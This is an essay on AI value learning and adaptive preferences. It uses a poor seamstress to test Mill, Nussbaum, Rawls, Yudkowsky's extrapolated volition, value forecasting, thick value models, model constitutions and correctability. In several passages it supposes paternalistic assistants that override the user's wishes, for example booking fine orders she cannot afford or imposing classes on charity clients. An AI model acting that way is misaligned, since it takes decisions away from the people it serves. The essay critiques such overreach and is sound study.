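Mill knew that some people try both higher and lower pleasures and settle for the lower. He blamed weakness in some cases, as when people ruin their health while knowing that health matters more. In others, he thought, people had lost the ability to enjoy anything better. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" and thought most young people soon lose it if they don't use it in their work or among the people around them. He also thought people lose their intellectual tastes because they have no time or opportunity to indulge them. If he was right, years of rushed piecework could leave the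 seamstress unable to judge fine sewing, and her verdict would then deserve less weight than that of someone with more time.

But the requirement to know both sides also disqualifies many secure people. A woman who has never worried about the rent is a poor judge of how much relief from that worry is worth, and Maslow noticed that people who have never gone hungry tend to underrate food. Someone who grew up poor is a better judge, though a lawyer who last skipped a meal 30 years ago may not remember it well. Mill's best judges would be people who have recently moved between poverty and security, in either direction, and they are a much smaller group than the secure.

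Mill's claim that the capacity for higher pleasures dies easily also makes his second step very hard to test. Suppose a tailor does fine work for ten years and then switches happily to making cheap shirts. Mill doubted that anyone still equally open to both pleasures had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower", so he would probably say that the tailor's capacity had died. If the only evidence for this is that the tailor now prefers making cheap shirts, the rule excludes every judge who would have preferred the lower pleasure.

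When competent judges differ, Mill lets the majority decide. If 60 of 100 judges preferred fine sewing, he would count it as the better pleasure in general, but an AI system that advised every seamstress on that basis might be wrong about 40 in every 100. Mill was also comparing pleasures apart from their consequences. A seamstress could agree with every judge that fine sewing is the better pleasure and still keep sewing plain shirts because the rent is due.

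### Wanting what one can get

In a fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used it to describe adaptive preferences, which are shaped by the limited options a person has had. The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. People who have lived with hardship for years may adjust their desires and feel content with very little, so a government that measured only contentment might conclude that they needed no help. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that many writers reject happiness as a measure of well-being for this reason.

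In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, meaning things that everyone should be able to do or be. She accepts that the list conflicts with what many women have wanted for themselves and with what men have wanted for them.

Someone could extend this reasoning to preference data and conclude that developers should give less weight to poor people's preferences. The argument would be that poor people have few options, that people with few options often come to want only what they can get, and that a preference held for that reason is weak evidence of what is good for them.

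The conclusion is too broad, because having few options doesn't show which of a person's preferences have adapted to them. An annotator who picks the fast seam may want the French seam but know she can't spare the time. Her choice is a sensible response to her situation. A developer who discounted it as a symptom of poverty would lose what she knows about living on very little, which most secure people don't know.

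Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* tries to avoid this mistake without giving up the concept of adaptive preferences. Khader thinks public institutions should sometimes intervene when deprived women have preferences that get in the way of their flourishing, but that they should do so by deliberating with the women, respecting their culture and working towards things they already deeply want. Lowering the weight on poor annotators' choices would involve no deliberation with the annotators, who would not even know about it.

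Paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good, is more dangerous for people in need because they are less able to refuse. Suppose a charity's AI system has learned from secure people that craft matters more than a little extra money, so it offers poor tenants sewing classes instead of help with the rent. A rich woman could ignore the same offer, but a tenant who relies on the charity has to take the classes or get no help at all.

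Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should aim to give people capabilities and leave them to decide whether to use them. Everyone should be able to eat well, for example, but anyone may fast. For the seamstress, this would mean enough money and time to do fine work if she wanted to. Nussbaum admits that this doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because her list of capabilities includes an ideal of critical choice that many people don't live by. Terlazzo argues that judging preferences by an idea of the good life, as Nussbaum does, respects people in only one of the two ways they deserve.

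Affluence shapes preferences too, so having more options doesn't guarantee that someone's preferences are independent of those options. A lawyer whose firm offers no part-time work may decide that free time is boring, and a family that moves to a rich suburb may come to feel that it needs a second car. If Offer is right that affluence weakens self-control, rich people may also have some preferences they would be glad to lose.

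Using adaptive preferences to defend premise 5 raises another problem, because a preference adapted to hardship can be hard to tell from wisdom. The remark that two coats are enough sounds like the fox's sour grapes when a poor woman makes it, but wise when a rich woman does. A devout farmer who finds her life full of purpose may have made peace with hardship, or she may understand something about meaning that richer people have lost. A developer who distrusted every preference that poverty might have shaped would discard much of the best evidence about restraint and meaning, two of the three values the argument is supposed to protect.

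### Liberty before further wealth

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls made a claim about political freedom that closely resembles the one Inglehart published the same year. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose in an "original position", an imaginary meeting where nobody knows their own place in society, abilities or plans for life. He thought they would give basic liberties, such as free speech and the vote, priority over wealth, so that society could not trade away anyone's liberty for higher incomes.

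This priority applies only once a society has developed far enough. Before then, Rawls thought, people could accept unequal liberty if that were necessary to reach a stage at which everyone could enjoy equal freedom. He gave roughly these reasons for thinking that such a stage exists:

1. As people become better off, further gains in wealth meet less and less urgent wants.
2. Meanwhile it becomes easier for them to use their freedoms, and they insist more on pursuing spiritual and cultural interests and having a say in the laws.
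3. Beyond some point it is therefore irrational, from the original position, to give up liberty for more wealth.

Rawls added that the first step holds only insofar as society doesn't create people's wants. If advertisers keep inventing things to buy, extra money may never seem less urgent. He also considered whether people might keep chasing wealth just to get ahead of each other, and replied that in a just society equal citizenship would give them the status they need. Even if he was right, we can infer little from this about the societies today's annotators live in.

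In 1973 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked Rawls's argument by comparing two people who would each do badly. The Pomona College course handout *Hart on Rawls on Liberty* reproduces the passage. One person lives in a society that has given up political liberties to become richer, and badly wants the liberties back but doesn't care about the money. The other lives at the bottom of a society just prosperous enough for liberty to take priority, and would gladly give up political liberties for a large rise in living standards. Hart thought Rawls needed everyone in the original position to regard the first person as worse off. But people in the original position don't know how strong their desires are, so they can't tell who is worse off. Once they learned this, some would rather be the first person and some the second.

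Hart suspected that Rawls had relied, without saying so, on his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who values politics and service to others too much to trade them for comfort.

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) agreed that Hart was right to be unconvinced. In a footnote, he withdrew the claim that wealth matters less and less compared with liberty as conditions improve. He denied relying on the public-spirited citizen, but accepted that his argument rested on some liberal idea of the person. He now argued that liberty takes priority because citizens are free and equal people who can cooperate fairly and form their own ideas of a good life. Even an overwhelming majority's preference can't override this priority. It still requires reasonably favourable conditions, but not an especially advanced economy. Rawls held that wealth matters because it helps people use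 their liberties, and did not claim that it makes them better judges.

The philosopher whose early argument most resembled premise 5 later gave up the part about growing richer. Hart's suspicion also applies to premise 5, since someone who admires thoughtful people doing careful work might present that ideal as a discovery about what everyone wants once secure. If craftsmanship deserves more weight than people currently give it, its defenders can argue for that directly, without claiming that secure people have better judgment.

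Even the 1971 argument would do little to give craftsmanship more authority. Liberty is useful to people with very different aims, and fine sewing is only one of those aims. Rawls's priority of liberty would equally protect the seamstress's freedom to take up fine sewing or to ignore it.

### What a better-informed self would want

Ideal-advisor theories define what is good for a person as what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want for them in their actual situation. The idea is most appealing when someone has made a simple mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. He wouldn't get the diamond if he were given the box he asked for.

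Yudkowsky's proposal extends this idea from one man's mistake to all of humanity. A superintelligent system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and leave options open where it couldn't predict them. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so the system wouldn't simply follow the majority.

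Being richer is not on the list. It is also missing from the summary of a later version in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which describes what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

There is a good reason to leave it out. Knowledge corrects Fred's mistake, but the seamstress isn't mistaken when she thinks she needs $80 a day. Imagining her rich would replace her problem with a different one. A sick man might want steak if he were well, but that doesn't mean his nurse should bring him one. If his healthy self cared about him, it would recommend soup. A secure version of the seamstress who remembered her real circumstances would probably tell her to pay the rent first.

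The other conditions could still account for security. "Knew more" might include knowing what it is like to live without worrying about money, but it should then also include knowing what it is like to be poor. "Thought faster" might make up for the time that poor people lack. The most promising condition is being the person one wishes to be. If the seamstress wishes that money mattered less to her, she already endorses the values she would have in security. She doesn't endorse them if she is proud of being hard-headed about money and thinks that comfortable people go soft.

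Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this difference, because the system would have to check whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before counting it. By the same principle, security should be one of the conditions only for people who want it to be, so a developer couldn't decide this once for everyone.

### More than one way to become secure

There may not be a single set of values that a person would hold if she were secure. The seamstress might win a lottery and take up fine sewing. She might open a workshop, employ 20 people and come to admire speed above everything. Her union might win higher pay for each shirt, and she might decide that solidarity matters more than fine sewing or speed. She ends up secure in each case but with different values, and there is no obvious reason to treat one set as her real values.

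*When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* examines why some poor women still prefer a subordinate place under men after receiving microfinance (small loans and similar services meant to make them more independent). It argues that neither adaptive preferences nor sensible choices under constraint fully explain this, and points instead to the need for recognition from other people. A loan is not security, since the borrower has to repay it. Still, the case suggests that a woman's values may depend as much on whose respect she needs as on how much money she has.

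Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where someone's future wishes are hard to predict because they could go several ways. An AI system could narrow the spread by pushing the seamstress down one path, but the resulting values would be partly its own work, so her later approval wouldn't prove much. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if their initial preferences were weak. The seamstress might therefore grow fond of either fine sewing or running a workshop, depending on which one an assistant talked her into.

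Kanwal and Tran therefore want AI systems to change people's preferences only without manipulation and in ways consistent with what people endorse on reflection. This test is stricter than asking whether people approve of the change afterward. Systems that aren't designed to change anyone can also fail it, since a shopping assistant that recommends plain shirts for ten years shapes its customers' tastes too.

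### The seamstress on each reading

Rawls's argument supports the seamstress's freedom to choose her work but not any particular choice, so it leads to the same result on all three readings. The other arguments lead to different results.

| Argument | Hidden value | Changed weight | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent judges | She can judge now if she has ever done fine work | She knows both kinds of work, but her verdict changes | She can't judge yet, so others would have to |
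| Adaptive preferences | Her options limit what she does, not what she wants | Hardship may have made money matter too much to her | Her indifference may come from hardship or may just be her taste |
| Better-informed self | It wants what she already wants | It depends on whether she wishes money mattered less to her | It depends on how she became secure |

If her love of fine work is hidden, premise 5 is easy to accept but hardly needed, since she wants the help already.

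The changed-weight reading is harder. Suppose that, in the earlier budget model, her b is 0.2 while she is poor and 0.5 after years of comfort. A defender of premise 5 would say hardship has distorted the first figure, while a critic could say comfort has distorted the second because she has forgotten how quickly money can run out. Both figures could also be right for their time, since savings are worth more to someone who may need them next month. Neither Mill nor Yudkowsky offers a way to tell from the figures alone which explanation is true.

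Premise 5 has the least support on the new-value reading. Other people would have to vouch for the value, and she might become secure in a way that never leads her to hold it.

### Correcting a system and getting ahead of a person

An AI system can serve the seamstress's later values in two ways. It can follow her present wishes and change course when her values change, or it can act now on values it expects her to hold later. Suppose an assistant chooses which orders she takes. If it follows her present wishes, it books plain shirts this year, and finer ones in five years if she asks for them. An assistant that acts on her expected values books fine shirts today because it predicts that she will be grateful, even though this would leave her unable to cover her rent.

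Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life a helpful person shouldn't act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes if the friend wouldn't readily agree with it, partly because people are so fond of meddling in others' lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. Yudkowsky applies this rule to humans and thinks a superintelligence, which might be able to read the friend's mind, needs different precautions. Today's assistants can't read minds, and when Ashkinaze and colleagues tested how well models inferred people's values from their choices, the models did worse than guessing. The rule for human friends therefore seems safer for today's assistants.

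He also grades guesses by their "distance" from what a person thinks now. At a short distance, the person would agree as soon as someone explained. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. A hidden love of fine sewing is a short distance away, but a new one is probably at least a medium distance away, because the seamstress can't now see why anyone would make a fine shirt that no customer will pay for.

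Values that people may hold only in the distant future can still justify warnings today. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't now understand. That is probably a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may not be a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today. Later in the essay he makes such rules optional, because he worries that they could make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. The distinction between protecting a future value and promoting it is still useful. If an assistant predicts that the seamstress will come to love fine sewing, it has a reason to warn her before she sells her best needles or signs a ten-year contract for plain shirts. She could still go ahead, and the prediction doesn't entitle the assistant to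 book fine shirts against her wishes.

Leaving correction to her later self is risky because her later self may never object. Maslow thought that some people lose their higher goals for good after long deprivation, and Mill thought the capacity for nobler feelings was easily killed, so she may lose hers before she is secure. If that happened, she would never ask for fine work, and an assistant that waited for her to ask would have records suggesting she was satisfied. The assistant could reduce this risk without deciding for her by looking for better-paid orders, which she already wants, and occasionally mentioning one that calls for careful work.

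## Ways of learning values that present choices do not show

An assistant can follow the seamstress's wishes only if its developers can learn them, and while she is short of money, her choices reveal little about whether she values careful work. Instead of relying on choices, developers could forecast what people will come to value, ask people for their reasons, agree on standards for the job an AI system does, write principles down in advance, or keep systems easy to correct. Which of the three readings is true determines whether any of these methods could detect that she cares about careful work, or would come to care about it.

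### Forecasting from past surveys

The most direct proposal is to predict what people would value if they were no longer short of money. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, suggests first testing whether language models can predict changes in values that have already happened. If they can, developers could use them to predict what people would value under stated conditions, such as abundance and plenty of time to deliberate, and use those predictions when deciding what AI systems should aim for. Ghenis has tried the first step but leaves forecasts that assume abundance for later work.

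The test used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. For each question, Ghenis calculated the share of people who gave the more liberal answer, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct the figures up to 2010, and asked it to predict the 2024 share. The table shows five of the 16 questions.

| Liberal answer | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
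| The government spends too little on health | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |

Across all 16 questions, the forecasts were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points when assuming that nothing would change after 2010. The model got the direction of change right on nearly every question, but it badly underestimated some of the largest changes, such as the one on abortion.

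This test was easier than it looks, because the model's training data ran until September 2021 and may have included information about public opinion during most of the 14 years it was supposed to predict. Ghenis acknowledges this problem and ran a fairer test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, but the actual figure was 55%.

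Assuming no change since 2021 would have given an error of 7 points, half of GPT-4o's. The model also gave a range of 66% to 72%, which was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the actual figure but did not contain it. Its forecast for marijuana was closer, but the actual figure was again outside the model's range.

Ghenis thinks the fall in acceptance may be temporary, or partly a result of the survey's move from face-to-face interviews to the web, where people may answer more frankly. But the survey was already mostly online in 2022, when acceptance was still 61%, so six of the seven points of decline came between two surveys that used much the same method.

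The best models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4o and may well forecast better, but they would still have to predict political reactions that nobody has seen yet. The uncertainty also grows quickly over longer periods. When Ghenis widened GPT-4o's forecast ranges to reflect its past errors, the range for 2050 support for legal marijuana ran from 57% to 103%.

### Rich people as a preview of abundance

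Ghenis connects forecasts to abundance by comparing rich and poor Americans today. In 2024, 43% of people in the lowest quarter of incomes accepted same-sex relations, compared with 67% in the highest quarter. Ghenis uses this gap as a guide to how far values might move if everyone became well off, because today's high earners live roughly as average people might under abundance.

Giving everyone the income of the top quarter would raise acceptance from 55% to 67% if income caused the whole gap, but would change nothing if schooling or city life caused it. Ghenis lists schooling and city life as possible causes in the limitations, and accepts that the gap does not show that rising incomes change values. Without that causal link, the gap cannot be used to predict what people would value in abundance. Such comparisons can be badly misleading. In Sweden, high earners believe more strongly in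 hard work, but lottery winners did not come to share that stronger belief.

Even if high income changes what people value, universal abundance might not have the same effect. High earners today are richer than most people around them, and universal abundance would not give anyone that advantage. Most of them also work for a living, so their answers can't show what people would value in a society where nobody had to work.

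None of the survey questions that Ghenis used measures craftsmanship, restraint or meaning. The closest to restraint is whether the government spends too little on the environment, which someone can believe without limiting their own consumption. Predicting how people will feel about craftsmanship would require decades of survey data on it.

If those surveys existed, a model might predict that 60% of seamstresses would prefer fine work after ten years of material security. This forecast would be most useful if the value were new, since nothing the seamstress says today could reveal it. But the forecast could not show whether she belonged to the 60%, or whether the 60% had cared about fine work all along.

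Forecasts are easy to produce, but nobody can check a forecast about abundance until abundance arrives. Whoever chooses the conditions a forecast assumes also has a lot of control over the result. Ghenis notes that a forecast assuming abundance and democratic deliberation would give different values from one assuming lasting inequality and polarised media, and wants developers to publish such assumptions and let the public challenge them. Ghenis would also forbid using forecasts to override people's explicit wishes without a democratic mandate. Under that rule, a forecast could give an assistant reason to ask the seamstress about fine work, but not to book it for her.

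### Asking for the reasons behind a choice

Another approach is to ask people why they choose as they do. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems to represent the answers in what they call thick models of value. They contrast these models with utility functions, which give higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers but don't include the reasons. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships gets the same numbers whether the reason is ambition or family pressure.

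A thick model would keep track of the reasons behind a person's values. It might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after their health to be there for their children. It would also separate values from passing tastes, fads and addictions. Edelman and colleagues compare this to grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. One version represents a value as a pattern in what a person pays attention to when choosing.

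In the earlier budget model, a learner could find out only one number, b, about the seamstress's love of careful work. A thick model might record that she checks whether a seam will survive washing, that she does this because people who buy cheap shirts can't afford to replace them, and that she stops checking when her rent is late. If she gave a similar reason for choosing her cooking pots, the learner could reasonably expect her to care about durable things in general, an expectation that a record of shirt sales would not support.

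On the hidden-value reading, interviewing is probably the best of the methods, because the seamstress can say what she would do with more money. But the interviewer still has to raise the subject. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and that finding out whether a person values integrity requires already knowing which trade-offs would test it. An interviewer who doesn't think to ask about seams will learn little about how much they matter to her, just as annotators can teach a model little about seams when no candidate response mentions them.

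On the changed-weight reading, an interviewer would find the value but couldn't measure how much it will matter later. If the seamstress says she worries about money because she once lost her home, the interviewer could still ask whether she would like that worry to fade. Her answer would help show whether she endorses the person she might become.

A learner could also avoid settling on one weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests using ranges in place of single numbers, partly because people may have no fixed rate at which they would trade one value for another. Suppose the learner records the seamstress's b as somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, and compares a lot of careful work (c = 7) with none (c = 0):

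| Income | Loss from spending less | Gain from care if b = 0.2 | Gain from care if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.08 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

At an income of 18, plain shirts are better for her whichever figure is right, so the assistant can book them without asking. At 40, the better choice depends on which figure is right, so the learner would leave the options unranked and the assistant would have a good reason to ask her.

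On the new-value reading, an interview would reveal at most related concerns, such as her preference for durable pots. A developer could only guess from these that she might come to enjoy fine sewing.

People's explanations are also not always reliable. Some annotators in Ghafouri and colleagues' study seemed to make up scores on the spot, and people can make up reasons too. Explanations may also reflect only a present need, since Maslow's hungry man could easily have explained why a good life consists of plenty of food.

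Deciding what counts as a value is also a problem. Edelman and colleagues object that correcting people's preferences for the effects of ignorance or addiction relies on outside judgments, such as what counts as full information. A similar objection applies to their own proposal to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure. The seamstress's concern with money could be a sensible value or the result of years of pressure, and whoever builds the thick model has to decide which it is, or decide how she gets to settle it herself.

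Collecting reasons is also slow. At $28 an hour, the lowest rate paid for Community Alignment, each judgment would cost $2.80 instead of about 47 cents if explaining it took as long as it did in *PERSONAJUDGE*. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

They also argue that a better record of people's values isn't enough if institutions ignore it. A social media company reduces a user's wish for connection to a count of active users, which its investors then reduce to quarterly revenue. Similarly, an assistant could know exactly why the seamstress loves careful work but be unable to help her if every buyer paid $4 a shirt.

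### Agreeing on standards for a job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy its user's preferences. Preferences change and depend on context, so it is unclear what serving them means once a person has changed her mind. The paper proposes that AI systems instead meet standards suited to their social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. It accepts that learning a reward from people's choices can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to compare everything that matters on a single scale.

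In the cotton dress example, the reward model favoured the fast seam because 73 of the 100 annotators did. If the annotators instead negotiated a standard for an AI sewing tutor, the other 27 could object to a tutor that never mentioned French seams. The 73 would have much less reason to object to one that explained the fast method and added a sentence about the slower one. Both groups might therefore accept a standard of describing both methods and saying how long each takes.

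That standard would help the seamstress on all three readings, even though the tutor would learn nothing about her from following it. She gets the instructions if she already loves fine work, and at least hears that such work exists if she might come to love it. Experienced tailors could also add knowledge to the standard that preference data lacks, such as what makes a seam good and when the difference matters.

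Deciding who would speak for values that nobody has voiced yet is harder. If the hidden-value reading is right, the seamstress can speak for hers, provided that someone covers the $80 she would lose by spending a day at the negotiations. On the changed-weight reading, she would speak mainly for speed and low cost, and might later wish she had asked for something else. On the new-value reading, she would have no reason to mention fine work.

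Materially secure craftspeople could raise the subject, but they can't claim to represent her, and they have their own interests. A tailor who sells expensive shirts, for example, would gain from a standard that made cheap ones look shoddy. Requiring the parties to renegotiate every few years would let people add values as they developed them, but each round would take time and money, and there are a great many roles. Whoever chooses which groups to invite would also have considerable power over the outcome.

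### Writing the values down

Developers can also state a value directly, even if no one has shown it in their choices. In constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers using written principles, and developers use the results as training data. A principle such as "mention a more careful method if there is one" could bring French seams into the training data even if no annotator had asked about them.

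*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principles that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on their intended character. It says that Claude's help should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". Claude should consider how well a user's life goes over the years as well as what the user wants right now, but it should also avoid paternalism and respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. In one example, a user says that their boss will fire them if they can't fix some code. Claude might notice the user's stress and consider whether to mention it.

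OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

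*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email or see that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". The model can raise such considerations and help the user think. But OpenAI's Model Spec warns against a model deciding for itself what a user truly wants or what society ought to choose in future, and it tells the model not to treat a prediction about what a user may eventually decide as a decision already made.

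An assistant could therefore ask the seamstress whether she wants to look for a buyer who pays for fine work, but it could not book fine shirts because it expected her to be grateful in ten years. On the hidden-value reading, this works well because a question may be all she needs. On the changed-weight reading, the question might prompt her to think about how much she wants money to matter. On the new-value reading, the question would probably seem pointless to her, and under the Spec, the assistant would leave the decision to her.

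An angry email is an easy example, because most people would see the mistake by the next morning. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A principle about deeper commitments is much harder to apply when the commitment may not exist yet.

Written principles can also be vague. Edelman and colleagues argue that developers can write principles in plain text without settling what values are, so they have to keep patching the text when it fails in new situations. Two models might both follow a principle about the seamstress's long-term flourishing, even if one took it to mean saving for her old age and the other took it to mean learning to make better shirts.

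OpenAI's five values do not include craftsmanship, restraint or meaning. The closest is care, which includes doing work that people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That standard applies to the model's own work, and a model could meet it by giving flawless instructions for the fastest way to make a seam.

The great attraction of this method is that a developer could add a value such as craftsmanship in an afternoon, but the developer could remove it just as quickly. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision dropped separate sections instructing models to love humanity and be curious, though traces of them remain. OpenAI had described the deleted material as style guidance, and Mowshowitz thinks that was a mistake.

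The company that writes the principles also has the final say over them. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct its models. One reason OpenAI gives for not using this power more freely is that training models to obey or ignore instructions according to its own view of what is good for society would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that trained its models to put craftsmanship ahead of users' requests would be doing the same on a smaller scale.

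*Positive Alignment* would let a system go further with the user's permission. It distinguishes "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition". The seamstress could tell her assistant to find her one fine order a month, even when she was tempted to turn it down for quicker money. This would work if she already loved fine work or wished that money mattered less to her. But on the new-value reading, she would never think to ask.

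### Leaving room to change course

Developers could also accept that they can't identify some values in advance, and build systems they can correct when those values appear. Both companies already want their models to be correctable, mainly in case training goes wrong. Askell and colleagues argue that a model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, so people must be able to find and fix them. They call their document "a perpetual work in progress" and expect parts of it to look misguided later. The new Model Spec also requires models to support correction and shutdown, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, argues more generally that humanity should keep control of its own future.

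Being able to correct a model would also help if its values were fine at first and people's values then changed. But someone has to notice that the model needs correcting, and a learner that is too sure of its first conclusion may miss the evidence.

The budget model can show how much early certainty matters. Suppose the seamstress now has an income of 40 and repeatedly chooses between c = 7 and c = 0, with the same inconsistency as before. She would pick the careful option 54.3% of the time if b is 0.5, and 43.4% of the time if b is 0. After each choice, a learner that considers only these two values of b should multiply its odds by the ratio of that choice's probabilities under each value. Each careful choice multiplies the odds that b is 0.5 by about 1.25, and each careless choice by about 0.81.

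If b really is 0.5, the number of choices it takes, on average, for the learner to consider that as likely as not depends on where it started:

| Initial probability that b is 0.5 | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 120 |
| 0.1% | about 290 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

If a learner assigns zero probability to a value while a person is poor, it will never learn that value, even if the person spends the rest of her life acting on it. Developers who want a system to learn values that appear later therefore need to leave some probability on values that nobody has shown yet, and to keep collecting data after people's circumstances change.

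This approach is the best fit for the new-value reading, because nobody has to know in advance what the seamstress will come to care about. It also works on the changed-weight reading if the system keeps checking. On the hidden-value reading, waiting until she is secure would waste years when someone could have asked her. The approach would fail on any reading if she lost her capacity for fine work before becoming secure, as Maslow and Mill feared some people do.

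Keeping her options open can also cost the seamstress money. Suppose a ten-year contract for plain shirts pays $2 a day more than a contract she could leave at any time. Over ten years of 250 working days each, that adds up to $5,000. Suppose, too, that if she came to love fine work after five years, being free to do it would be worth $10 a day to her, or $12,500 over the other five years. The flexible contract is then worth more on average only if the chance of her coming to love fine work is above 40%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and $5,000 means a great deal to someone who needs $80 a day to get by. An assistant could set out the figures, but she should make the decision.

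Users have less control than the company over what a model learns. Askell and colleagues say that supporting human oversight means not undermining the people with proper authority to check and correct the system, which is different from doing whatever individual users want. The seamstress can tell her assistant that she now wants fine orders, but she can't change how the company trains the next model. *Positive Alignment* therefore favours many legitimate centres of oversight over a single institution. For example, a tailors' association or a union of garment workers might adapt a model for its members and revise it as their wishes changed. Without such a group, even if thousands of seamstresses corrected their own assistants, the next model would still start by recommending the fast seam unless the company decided to learn from those corrections.
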